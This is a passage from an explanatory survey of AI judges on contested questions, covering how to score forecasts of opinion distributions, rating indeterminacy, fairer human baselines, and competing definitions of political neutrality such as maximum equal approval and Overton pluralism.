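| Even split | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.20 | 0.17 |

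For forecast A, the total variation is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0 + 0), or 0.20. The missing 20 percent are one step away, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.2 × 1 ÷ 3, or 0.07. In forecast B they are three steps away, so the distance is 0.2 × 3 ÷ 3, or 0.20. Forecast A at least gets the direction of opinion right, and only the Wasserstein distance reflects this.

The even split in the last row requires no knowledge of the group, yet it does as well as the other two on total variation and better than B on the Wasserstein distance. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with an even split's score on the same questions.

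In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) found a real case of this. They had the model OLMo 3.1 32B state percentages without telling it to represent any country, then compared these with World Values Survey answers from 66 countries and regions. Mongolia was the second-closest match, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, so the model's fairly even percentages happened to fit them.

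When Liu and colleagues named the country in the prompt, the models' stated percentages matched the survey more closely than their answer probabilities did. The score was 1 minus the Wasserstein distance in the last column above, averaged over questions. For three models, it was between 0.84 and 0.88 for the stated percentages and between 0.77 and 0.80 for the probabilities. The two methods identified a country's most common answer about equally well, so the stated percentages did better because they matched the shape of the distribution more closely. Real opinion averaged 0.77 on a measure of how evenly answers are spread. The stated percentages slightly exaggerated how divided people were, averaging between 0.83 and 0.87, and the probabilities greatly understated it, averaging between 0.17 and 0.51.

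On 37 percent of the questions, the answer a model estimated to be most common in a country differed from the one it was most likely to give when told to answer as a typical person from that country. This is a serious problem for researchers who use models to stand in for survey respondents. It matters less for a judge that reports opinion, because the judge reports the estimated percentages, and these can be accurate even when the model's answer as a typical person doesn't match them.

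Liu and colleagues proposed taking a weighted average of the two distributions. In tests with six models and three sets of survey data, the top answers then matched on 96 percent of questions, up from 72 percent. But the average total variation from people's real answers rose from 0.29 to 0.34, so a judge that only has to report opinion should keep the stated percentages.

Even then, 0.29 is a large error, because it means that a typical forecast put 29 of every 100 people under the wrong answer. The models might do better on ordinary questions, since two of the three datasets consisted of survey questions picked because groups or countries disagreed strongly about them. But a developer who wants a judge for contested questions needs it to work on questions like these.

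Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison for ratings of AI-written answers. GPT-4o's full set of probabilities was closer to people's helpfulness ratings than its single most likely score was, with Wasserstein distances of 0.19 and 0.22. When people had compared two answers instead of rating one, using the full set of probabilities helped little.

### When a rater accepts more than one answer

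These measures assume that the human distribution is right. But most rating tasks use forced choice, so raters must pick exactly one option even though some think more than one is reasonable. If a remark is toxic on one reading and harmless on another, a careful rater may accept both "yes" and "no" and then choose one for reasons the task doesn't record.

The latest version of Guerdan and colleagues' paper, now called *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), models this problem. It distinguishes the option that a rater picks from the rater's response set, meaning all the options that the rater considers reasonable. For a question with the answers "yes" and "no", there are three possible response sets: only "yes", only "no", and both. The two kinds of rating are connected by an equation:

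O = F(Eθ*)

- θ* (theta star) lists the share of raters who would hold each response set if they did the task carefully.
- E is a table of errors. It gives the probability that a rater who holds one response set reports another by mistake, for instance by overlooking an option.
- F is a table of forced choices. It gives the probability that a rater with a certain response set picks each option when only one is allowed.
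- O is the forced-choice result, meaning the share of raters who pick each option.

To use the equation, one starts with the raters' considered views, applies the errors, and then applies the forced choices.

Suppose that 40 percent of raters find only "yes" reasonable, 20 percent find only "no" reasonable, and 40 percent accept both. Nobody makes mistakes, so E changes nothing. When a developer asks an AI judge the same question many times, it gives the same response sets in the same proportions. When forced to choose, the raters who accept both pick "no", perhaps because they hesitate to accuse anyone of being toxic, but the judge picks "yes" in the runs where it accepts both.

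| | Accept only "yes" (40%) | Accept only "no" (20%) | Accept both (40%) | Forced-choice result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | pick "yes" | pick "no" | pick "no" | 40% "yes", 60% "no" |
| AI judge | pick "yes" | pick "no" | pick "yes" | 80% "yes", 20% "no" |

The people and the judge hold identical views, but their majorities are opposite, so a test that uses the majority answer as its key marks the judge wrong. Comparing the full distributions doesn't solve the problem, since the total variation distance between a 40–60 split and an 80–20 split is 0.40. The difference disappears only if the evaluator compares response sets, which include every answer a respondent would accept. For both the people and the judge, 80 percent of these sets include "yes" and 60 percent include "no", with some including both.

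Mistakes would change the result again. If a tenth of the people who accept both answers overlooked "no", 36 percent would appear to accept both and 44 percent would appear to accept only "yes". The forced-choice result would then be 44 percent "yes" and 56 percent "no".

A judge can also match people's forced-choice answers exactly while disagreeing with them about which answers are reasonable. Imagine a second judge that accepts only "yes" in 40 percent of runs and only "no" in the other 60 percent. Its forced-choice result is 40 to 60, the same as the people's, but 80 percent of the people think "yes" is reasonable, while the judge accepts it in only 40 percent of runs. If a website removes any remark that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic, it would remove this remark based on the people's ratings but keep it based on the judge's.

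Guerdan and colleagues prove that collecting more forced choices can't resolve this ambiguity unless the task tells raters how to choose when several options seem reasonable. Without that instruction, infinitely many combinations of response sets produce the same forced-choice result.

They then examined how much this matters in practice, using 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models. Each model rated every item ten times in each format. The models differed widely in how they chose a single answer when more than one was acceptable. For example, when a model rated a summary as not fluent, the probability that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53, depending on the model.

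These differences changed which judge looked best. On a task about toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of the eight judges and Mistral Small seventh when the researchers compared forced choices. When they compared response sets, Mistral Small ranked first. Claude's decisions about which comments to filter out were 30 percent less consistent with people's than Mistral's were.

The rankings depend on an assumption about people's response sets, however. The existing datasets recorded only which option people had picked, so the researchers simulated the response sets, using a range of values similar to those they had measured in the models. When fewer than about 20 to 30 percent of people who pick "no" would also accept "yes", the best measure based on forced choices selected judges almost as good as those selected with response sets. That measure, a form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence,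 heavily penalises a judge for giving almost no probability to an answer that people often choose. The researchers also assumed that everyone with the same response set resolves doubt in the same way on a given item. This would be false if, for example, liberals who accepted both answers tended to pick "yes" and conservatives who accepted both tended to pick "no".

The best remedy is to add an option such as "maybe", with an instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. If that isn't possible, evaluators can ask raters to mark every answer they find reasonable. For an existing dataset, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both kinds of rating for only 100 items let them estimate F and choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets. Whoever uses the judge can then decide what to do with the doubtful cases. A children's website might remove everything that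 could reasonably be called toxic, while a political forum might keep it.

### How pooled labels flatter the judge

Many evaluators still compare how well a judge agrees with gold labels, which pool several people's ratings, with how well those people agree with each other. For example, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with labels pooled from five experts about as well as the experts agreed among themselves, and cites this as support for using the judge at scale.

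*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI judges for software engineering, argues that this comparison is unfair to the people. A pooled label, such as the median of six ratings, is steadier than any one person's rating because individual quirks partly cancel out. The judge is compared with that steadier label, while each person is compared with other individuals, whose quirks remain. A fair comparison would take one person out of the panel and measure how well that person matches the pooled label of the rest.

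They applied this to three existing datasets. The first contains 1,163 summaries of computer code, each with three ratings. The second contains 400 messages in which programmers described a change to a program, rated by six people. The third contains 124 pieces of code that nine students rated for readability. Agreement is measured on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. "Disputed" items are those in the group on which the raters agreed least.

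| Task and judge | Judge with pooled label | People with each other | One person with the others' pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Whether a message explains the reason for a change, GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The same, disputed messages only | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Whether a summary covers the code's content (Java), GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
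| The same, disputed summaries only | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

On the first two tasks, the judges seem slightly better than people by the usual comparison (the first two columns of figures), but the last column shows the opposite. Over all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the human baseline on every criterion, although the difference for readability could be due to chance.

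The judges' apparent lead is largest on disputed items, which matter most for contested questions. On the disputed half of the messages, GPT-4's lead over people fell from 0.23 to 0.06 with the fairer baseline, and the remaining lead could be chance. When the researchers compared GPT-4 with individual raters instead of a pooled label, it kept a small lead of 0.07.

The fairer baseline made no difference for the disputed summaries, but the judge's lead there has another explanation. The researchers had selected these summaries because their three human ratings differed, so agreement among those ratings was bound to be low, while the judge's scores played no part in the selection. To test this explanation, the researchers put one human rating in the judge's place and used only the other two to decide which summaries were disputed. The human rating led by 0.48 for Java programs and 0.39 for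 Python programs, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. Since a human rating gets the same advantage, the lead is no evidence that the AI judge is better than people.

Newer models weren't consistently better than the older judges. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 0.59, 0.49 and 0.52 on the Java summaries, where the human baseline was 0.84. Two systems that combine the ratings of several AI agents weren't consistently better either, though both matched the human baseline on readability. The researchers reused the original studies' prompts, which had worked best for the older models, so the newer ones might do better with their own prompts.

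*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) also found that a judge's performance depended heavily on how much five human annotators agreed. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. A judge can therefore get a high overall score by doing well on the easy items, so evaluators should report its score on the disputed items separately.

He and colleagues recommend this too, but they also propose a single score that gives disputed items less weight. In the test of whether messages explained a change, the disputed half of the items received only 17 percent of the weight. This weighting is sensible for ranking judges that give one rating per item, because human ratings of disputed items are a poor guide to what that rating should be. It is less suitable for a judge meant to describe disagreement, because it gives little weight to the items people disagree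 about.

Their fairer baseline has a similar limitation, because it tests whether a judge is as good as one more panel member, who would still give only one rating. If three people rate a summary 1 and three rate it 5, a judge that answers 3 matches the median exactly but agrees with none of them. Only a comparison of the whole distributions would reveal this.

### A correct report and a correct answer

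Contested questions have no accepted answer to check an AI judge against, but researchers can find out how a group answers them by surveying its members. What people believe is a matter of fact, as Wales told Wikipedia's editors. If an AI judge states that "60 percent of American doctors think so", people who disagree about the question itself can check that figure against the same survey.

The survey used to check a judge's forecast has to be precise enough. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen doctors say yes, the true share among all doctors could easily be anywhere from about 50 to 70 percent, so a judge that forecasts 55 percent may be closer to the truth than the survey is. The evaluators also need to use questions whose results the judge has not seen. Otherwise, it may be repeating a published poll from its training data, which is no evidence that it can forecast opinion on a question nobody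 has polled. Finally, they have to choose which group to survey, and that choice can change the answer the judge is scored against. *Whose Gold?* (2026) discusses this problem for panels of raters.

If a judge passes such a test, people have good reason to trust its account of what the group thinks, but no additional reason to believe the majority. Koehler's panel of economists, for example, was almost evenly divided over the effect of a higher minimum wage on jobs. A judge that forecast the division exactly would get a perfect score without providing any new evidence about that effect. Similarly, if nine in ten nutritionists had believed the decimal-point story about spinach in 2005, a judge that reported this would have been right about the nutritionists, but the story would still have been false.

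Scores for agreement with people can fall as a judge improves. The readability ratings that He and colleagues used came from computer science students. If a model correctly rated a piece of code as confusing when most of the students had missed the problem, it would match their ratings less closely, which would count as an error. Finding out whether the model or the students were right would require evidence other than their ratings, such as how long programmers take to understand the code or how many mistakes they make when they change it.

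## Whose disagreement should be reported?

An AI judge can forecast one group's opinions perfectly and still mislead a user who wanted to know about a different group. Suppose a user asks whether a country should adopt a carbon tax, which charges companies for the carbon dioxide they emit. The judge could report how reliable published sources treat the question, as a Wikipedia article would. It could instead report what surveyed experts think or what the general public thinks, or give an account that both supporters and opponents of the tax would accept as fair.

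Koehler's panel of economists provides figures for the experts. The nearest figures for the public come from *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,208 Americans about 60 divisive questions. Sixty people answered a question about whether the government should strictly regulate carbon emissions or let companies emit carbon to help the economy grow. Poole-Dayan and colleagues sorted them into three groups: 49 who wanted strict rules, 8 who wanted companies left free to emit, and 3 who wanted regulation balanced against its economic cost.

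| Reference group | What the judge would report |
|---|---|
| Published reliable sources | Each view in proportion to its prominence in the literature |
| Surveyed economists | 93% think a carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules, and 2% disagree |
| General public | 82% want strict rules on emissions, 13% want companies left free to emit, and 5% want a compromise |
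| The opposing sides | The case for the tax and the case against it, in a form that supporters and opponents approve equally |

All four reports could be accurate, but a reader of the economists' figures might think the matter settled, while a reader of the last report might think it evenly balanced.

The economists and the public also answered different questions. An economist can agree that a carbon tax is the cheapest way to cut emissions and still oppose it because it would raise heating bills for poor households. Economists' study of taxes is a good reason to trust them on costs, but not on how much a poor household's heating bill should matter. A judge would therefore do better to report economists' views on the tax's effects, and the views of the public or the opposing sides on whether those effects are worth having.

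Readers can look up published sources without running a survey. But the result depends on which publications count, as it did with the 40 sources on the king's death.

A figure for "the public" can also hide large errors. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, where 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still reports the correct overall split of 50 to 50. If the groups were political parties, an AI judge that made this mistake would badly misreport the views of both parties even though its national figure was correct.

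### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), by Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes "maximum equal approval" as a rule for answering people on opposing sides. Researchers show an answer to people on each side and ask whether it fairly includes their view among others, not whether it is the answer they would have liked best. Under the rule, the AI then gives the answer with the highest approval rate among those that both sides approve of equally often.

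Here is an invented example with five answers about a carbon tax:

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: argues for the tax | 75% | 45% | 30 |
| B: covers both sides but favours the tax | 72% | 60% | 12 |
| C: gives the best case for each side | 68% | 67% | 1 |
| D: says that the question is complicated, and stops | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| E: argues against the tax | 46% | 74% | 28 |

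Answer D has the smallest difference, but both sides prefer C, so the rule excludes D. Among the other four, switching from one answer to another raises one side's approval only by lowering the other's. Economists call such a set the Pareto frontier. C has the smallest difference of these four, so the rule selects it.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, write the rule as a formula:

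y* = the answer y in P that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

P is the Pareto frontier, and s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval scores. With only a few answers to choose from, the formula can give odd results. Suppose the frontier contains one answer approved by 90 percent of supporters and 60 percent of opponents, and another approved by 55 percent of supporters and 61 percent of opponents. The formula picks the second, though its approval is 35 points lower among supporters and only one point higher among opponents. A developer could avoid this by choosing the answer for which the lower of the two approval scores is highest, which here is the first. Stray and colleagues also tried that version, and it gave similar results on their data.

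Stray considered a simpler definition, under which a neutral AI would never change anyone's political opinions. He rejected it because such an AI would have to hide good arguments from people they might persuade. He thinks neutrality matters because it lets people who disagree trust the same source of information, and he bases equal treatment on respect for people rather than on the merits of their views.

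Stray presents his rule as a quantitative form of Wikipedia's neutrality policy, but the passage he quotes expresses the older idea of neutrality, which Sanger wants to revive. Creationists' disapproval would count against an article on evolution under Stray's rule, but not under Wikipedia's due weight policy.

### The test on 20 American issues

Stray and colleagues tested the rule on issues including abortion, gun control and a carbon tax. For each issue they used ten questions, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it. They collected eight answers to each question. Five were the default answers of five AI models, and GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one for each side and one balanced. The balanced answer had one short paragraph from each side's perspective and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

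The 7,434 participants were all from the United States. Each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The main results are based on how strongly they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", on a scale where 0 means "strongly disagree", 0.5 is the midpoint, 0.75 means "agree" and 1 means "strongly agree". The last column of the table gives the share of issues on which an answer won under the rule.

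| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Won under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

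The two sides' average approval of the balanced answers differed by only 0.01, and each side rated them about 0.06 lower than answers that argued its own case. This suggests that a developer could offer balanced answers without driving away many partisan users. Approval fell much more on some issues, by 26 percent among conservatives on abortion and by 14 percent among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

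The scores are average ratings, not shares of people who approved. Stray and colleagues describe approval as high because every issue had an answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, but 0.60 is closer to the midpoint of the scale than to "agree".

How much participants' ratings fell between an answer that argued only their side and a balanced one depended on the survey question. When they rated whether the answer was fair, the drop was 2 percent or less. People apparently find it fair when an AI leaves out their opponents' views. Approval from one side is therefore weak evidence that an answer is balanced, so the rule needs ratings from both sides.

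Liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok, and the gap was largest for GPT-5.4. On a few issues, such as school vouchers and whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most models' default answers got more approval from conservatives. Grok's average approval was nearly equal on both sides partly because its answers leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation. A gap in approval does not by itself show that an answer is wrong. If the evidence on a minimum wage favoured one side, an accurate summary would probably please that side more.

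Stray and colleagues left out purely factual disputes. They asked whether people favour carbon taxes, for example, but not whether the climate is changing. They expect the rule to encourage accuracy anyway, because people will object to misleading arguments from their opponents, but they have not tested this. The rule would not discourage errors that both sides share, because neither side would object to them.

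### Who counts as a side?

The 2026 test gave every issue two sides, but many disputes have more. Stray would include views that many people hold or that have consequences for many people, and thinks evaluators can handle perhaps three to five groups. He compares choosing which views to include with how Wikipedia's editors decide which views are "fringe". His answer also depends on the user. He would not burden most people with arguments for a flat Earth, but he would include the best ones for a user who believes in it.

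Stray and colleagues suggest a more mechanical method that groups people by how similar their opinions are. If an evaluator allows *k* sides in a population of *n* people, any group of at least *n*/*k* people with similar views is guaranteed representation. Among the 60 people who answered the question about carbon emissions, allowing three sides would set the threshold at 20. The 49 people who wanted strict rules would meet it, but the eight who wanted no regulation would not. They would be guaranteed representation only if the evaluator allowed at least eight sides, which would lower the threshold to 7.5 or less. The method avoids arguments over which views to include, but someone still has to choose *k*.

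Another objection is that treating two sides equally favours the side that already has more power. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval helps small groups, since a minority's approval counts as much as a majority's, and that people often disagree about which side has more power. They accept that some situations may call for unequal weights. Their first reply works for small groups without influence, but equal weight would also help small, powerful groups, such as the owners of an industry that a tax would hurt.

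### Overton pluralism

The Overton window is the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer has Overton pluralism if it includes all the reasonable views on a question. Let H be the set of views that people support and M the set of views in the model's answer. Wu and Bodhwani recommend two measures, in which the bars mean "the number of views in":

Coverage = |M ∩ H| ÷ |H|

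Validity = |M ∩ H| ÷ |M|

M ∩ H is the set of views that appear both in the model's answer and among the views people hold. Coverage is the share of people's views that the answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer's views that people support. If people hold three views and an answer lists those three and three that nobody holds, its coverage is 1 but its validity is 0.5. Without validity, a model could raise its score by inventing opinions.

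The benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues measures coverage. Participants wrote their opinion on a question, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with similar views. A model covered a group's view if the group rated its answer at least 4 on average.

On carbon emissions, OpenAI's o4-mini covered only the call for strict rules, and Llama 4 Maverick covered only the compromise. Each covered one of the three views, so each scored 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each view by the number of people who hold it, which gives o4-mini 49 ÷ 60, or 0.82, and Llama 4 Maverick 3 ÷ 60, or 0.05. Leaving out the majority's view counts the same as leaving out a view held by three people under the first score, but lowers the second score much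 more.

Over all 60 questions, unweighted coverage ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score to only 0.69. The models averaged 0.48 on the weighted score, less than the 0.52 an answer would get by covering only the most common view each time. Part of this may be due to the method, because people in a large group often disagree about whether an answer represents them, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

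Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, predict the participants' ratings on the 15 political questions. Its predictions ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.88, but it overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People's ratings put Claude seventh of eight, while the predicted score would have put it second.

Developers can train models to cover more views. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded small models for matching a list of reference views and for not repeating themselves. One model's average score on matching those views rose to 46.7, from 27.2 when it was only instructed to give several perspectives. An AI generated the reference views and people reviewed them, so a high score does not show that the model covers what a particular population thinks. Models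 can also cover fewer views once a user has revealed an opinion, as *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found.

The method depends on what counts as a "reasonable" view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept a view if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. The second condition allows popular errors to count as reasonable. In *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) take the idea of reasonable pluralism from the philosopher John Rawls and note that he deliberately left "reasonable" vague. They also warn that presenting opposing views as equals can create false balance.

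### How these rules differ from due weight

Neither Stray's maximum equal approval nor Overton pluralism gives a view space according to its support among reliable sources. If 38 of 40 good sources supported a carbon tax, an editor following due weight would give most of the section to the case for it. Under maximum equal approval, the opponents' approval would still count for half, and they would probably want more than a twentieth of the text. Overton coverage would treat one clear sentence and ten paragraphs the same, as long as the people who held the view felt represented. Even the weighted score counts survey respondents rather than publications.

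This makes both rules more suitable for values than for facts. If the question is whether a tax is fair, a survey shows what people value, and a specialist's publications have no special authority. But opponents' disapproval of a tax is a poor reason to shorten the description of the evidence on how much it would cut emissions.

Stray and colleagues argue that coverage ignores a real trade-off, because adding another view never lowers an answer's coverage, even though a longer answer is harder to read and one group may dislike hearing from another. The formula does ignore this trade-off, but the survey could still detect some of the harm, since a group that disliked the additions might rate the answer below 4.

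### Standards written by experts

A developer can also ask experts to decide what a neutral answer looks like, instead of asking them about the question itself. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe standards that Forum AI, an organisation that evaluates AI models, developed from interviews with senior journalists, policymakers, intelligence analysts and academics. A rater first decides what type of request the user made, and then applies the rules for that type:

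- If the user asks for an argument for one side, the model should write it. Refusing is a failure of neutrality.
- If the question contains a false premise or loaded wording, the model should correct it without leaning too far the other way.
- If the user asks what should happen, the model should present the views in a balanced way without steering.
- If the model calls an issue nuanced, it has to describe real complexity and not use the word to disguise a one-sided answer.

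The standards also forbid treating a claim with weak evidence as equal to one with strong evidence, so they are closer to due weight than Stray's rule is. They also differ from his rule on requests for advocacy. A persuasive essay against a carbon tax can be neutral under the experts' standards if the user asked for it, but most supporters of the tax would presumably not approve of it.

Two experts separately applied the standards to about 160 answers, and their agreement was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. An AI judge scored 0.86 out of 1 against the final expert verdicts, on a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Agreement on whether an answer leaned left or right was 0.65, just under the minimum of 0.67 that Goldfarb and colleagues had set.

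These figures show that people can apply the rules consistently, but Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another panel might have written different rules. When experts still disagreed about an answer after a larger group had discussed it, a majority vote decided its label. The AI judge therefore learned a single verdict even where the experts reasonably disagreed about neutrality itself. Goldfarb and colleagues plan to record such disagreements in future.

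*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) used the standards to rate four models' answers to 3,135 political prompts in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on neutrality 83 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 82 percent, GPT-5.5 75 percent and Grok 4.3 70 percent. Among failed answers with a clear lean, left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 5 to 1 for Gemini, 13 to 1 for Claude and 16 to 1 for GPT-5.5. For Grok, right-leaning ones outnumbered left-leaning ones by about 4 to 1.

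Stray and colleagues' participants on both sides approved of an earlier version of Grok almost equally, so an average across issues could have made Grok look like the most neutral of the five models. By the experts' standards, Grok 4.3 was the least neutral of four. The versions and prompts differed, but part of the contrast may arise because opposite leans cancel out in an average, while the experts' standards count each lean as a failure. Outsiders cannot fully check the experts' verdicts because Forum AI keeps the complete flowcharts private.

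### What the US government and AI companies ask for

In July 2025 the White House issued "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to Stray and colleagues, it requires "ideologically neutral" AI from all government contractors, but it remains unclear how to define or measure neutrality in an AI model. A contractor whose AI covered every popular view could still fail a test based on equal approval or on experts' rules.

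The companies' stated aims differ too. Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote Meta, which said when announcing Llama 4 that it wanted the model to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue" and not to favour some views over others. Fisher and colleagues cite Anthropic as having used standing instructions to steer a model away from subjective political questions. A model that followed such instructions would favour neither side but would not articulate either side's case.

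OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have run their own tests of political bias. Stray and colleagues, who offer a rival test, complain that the companies disclose too little about their methods, do not check the results against people's judgements, and measure only a lean towards American liberals or conservatives. Their own data support the last complaint, since participants' opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to their positions on that scale.

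Meta reported that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3. In the survey by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, however, Llama 4 Maverick covered slightly fewer views than Llama 3.3 (0.385 versus 0.398). That difference is too small to show that Llama 4 got worse, but there is no sign that reducing its lean made more people feel represented.

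## Should an AI judge report disagreement instead of giving a verdict?

An AI judge that reports how a group divides leaves its own answer out. The case for having it do so on contested questions rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can check a verdict on a question that has no answer key.
2. Anyone can check a report of how a named group divides, by surveying the group or reading what it has published.
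3. One model gives its verdicts to a very large number of people, so its mistakes and leanings spread widely.
4. Readers who know how opinion divides can weigh the views themselves.
5. An AI judge should therefore report the division and leave the verdict to its readers.

### Testing the premises

Readers can check at least part of some verdicts. If an AI judge concludes that a city should raise its minimum wage because a neighbouring city did so without losing jobs, a reader can look up the neighbour's employment figures. Later events can also test some verdicts, such as a prediction that a carbon tax will cut emissions by a tenth, but they won't settle whether the tax is fair. The premise that nobody can check a verdict is therefore true of values and, for the time being, of many disputed facts.

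Breaking a verdict into parts can show where judges differ. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 21 AI judges on pairs of answers selected because the judges disagreed about which was better. They agreed on the winner 49.8 percent of the time, but on narrower attributes, such as whether an answer was harmful, they agreed 84.3 percent of the time. Seven people judging 21 such pairs showed the same pattern, agreeing 57.6 percent of the time on the winner and 92.8 percent on the attributes. A developer could report the attributes and let users decide how much each one matters. This would help less with factual accuracy, because judges who chose different winners agreed about it only 64.2 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for harmfulness.

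Reports of disagreement can in principle be checked against surveys, but nobody can run a survey for every question a user might ask. A developer can instead survey people on a random sample of questions. If the judge's forecasts are accurate on that sample, users have some reason to trust its forecasts on similar questions. Verdicts about values can't be tested this way, because even a sample of them has no answer key. Being testable is an advantage of reporting disagreement, though the large errors that Liu, Kaneko and Chu measured suggest that many models would do badly on the test.

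As for reach, Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which talking to an AI model changed people's political attitudes, even when nobody intended to persuade them. Newspapers influence many people too, but their readers can compare one paper with another. Comparing AI models is less useful, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that correlated errors left a panel of nine AI judges with about two effective votes. A common formula shows how this can happen:

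effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, the result is about 2. If each judge is right 70 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority of nine is right about 90 percent of the time. Two such judges who toss a coin when they disagree are right 70 percent of the time, the same as one judge alone.

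An AI judge that wrongly tells millions of people that scientists are evenly split could do as much harm as one that gives them a wrong verdict. Fisher and colleagues suggest a remedy that doesn't require reports, which is to have many models whose answers to the same question differ by more than a set amount. Stray and colleagues would rather have some models that both sides trust, because they fear that each side will otherwise rely on its own models.

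Readers are least able to weigh views themselves when the question is one of technical fact. Someone who has never studied virology has little basis for choosing between two virologists' opposing accounts of a gene sequence. Koehler's experiments suggest that such a reader may see more disagreement than there is, and Fisher and colleagues warn that long lists of views can overload people. Many readers will adopt the majority's answer, so the report will work like a verdict. Readers are better able to weigh views on questions of value, where specialists have no special authority.

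The argument for reporting disagreement is therefore convincing for questions of value. For disputed facts, a report of expert opinion is useful evidence, but the reader still has to rely on somebody's judgement.

### Judges that have to decide

Many AI judges don't write for readers. A website may use one to screen for toxic remarks, and the site must either remove each remark or leave it up. If the judge reports that 45 percent of people would call a remark toxic, somebody still has to choose what percentage is enough to remove it, and applying that threshold produces a verdict.

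Suppose 60 percent of people would call remark A toxic, 45 percent remark B, and 30 percent remark C. A moderator would remove one remark with a threshold of 50 percent, two with 40 percent, and all three with 25 percent. If a chatbot wrote the remarks, an evaluator could call a third, two thirds or all of its output toxic, depending on the threshold, without any change in what people think. Guerdan and colleagues call the choice of threshold "a policy determination". In Civil Comments, a widely used dataset of online remarks, the threshold is one half.

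Reporting disagreement doesn't remove the verdict, so the objection is right about that, but it does separate what people think from what the website does about it. Someone whose remark is removed can ask whether the 45 percent was wrong or the threshold was too low, and the website's operators can answer if they publish both figures.

Developers who use judges to train other models face a similar problem. A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score and calculates how often people will prefer answer A to answer B:

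share preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

The scores are a and b, and e is about 2.718. If 60 percent of people prefer A, the scores should differ by about 0.41. If the developer records only that A won, training keeps pushing the scores further apart, because the formula approaches 100 percent only as the gap becomes very large. Recording the 60 percent prevents this. But a model that learns to write whatever scores highest will still write A every time, and the 40 percent who prefer B will never get B.

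Some tasks allow a judge not to take a side. AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset that Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos published in 2023, has four labels: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, and not enough evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether AI judges use the conflicting-evidence label when they should. The instructions described the label in detail, forbade the judges to pick a side in such cases, and gave three examples. On 150 claims labelled as conflicting, a panel of three judges still picked a side 18.7 percent of the time, and four newer judges working alone did so between 21 and 48 percent of the time. They also picked a side about as often when the evidence was insufficient.

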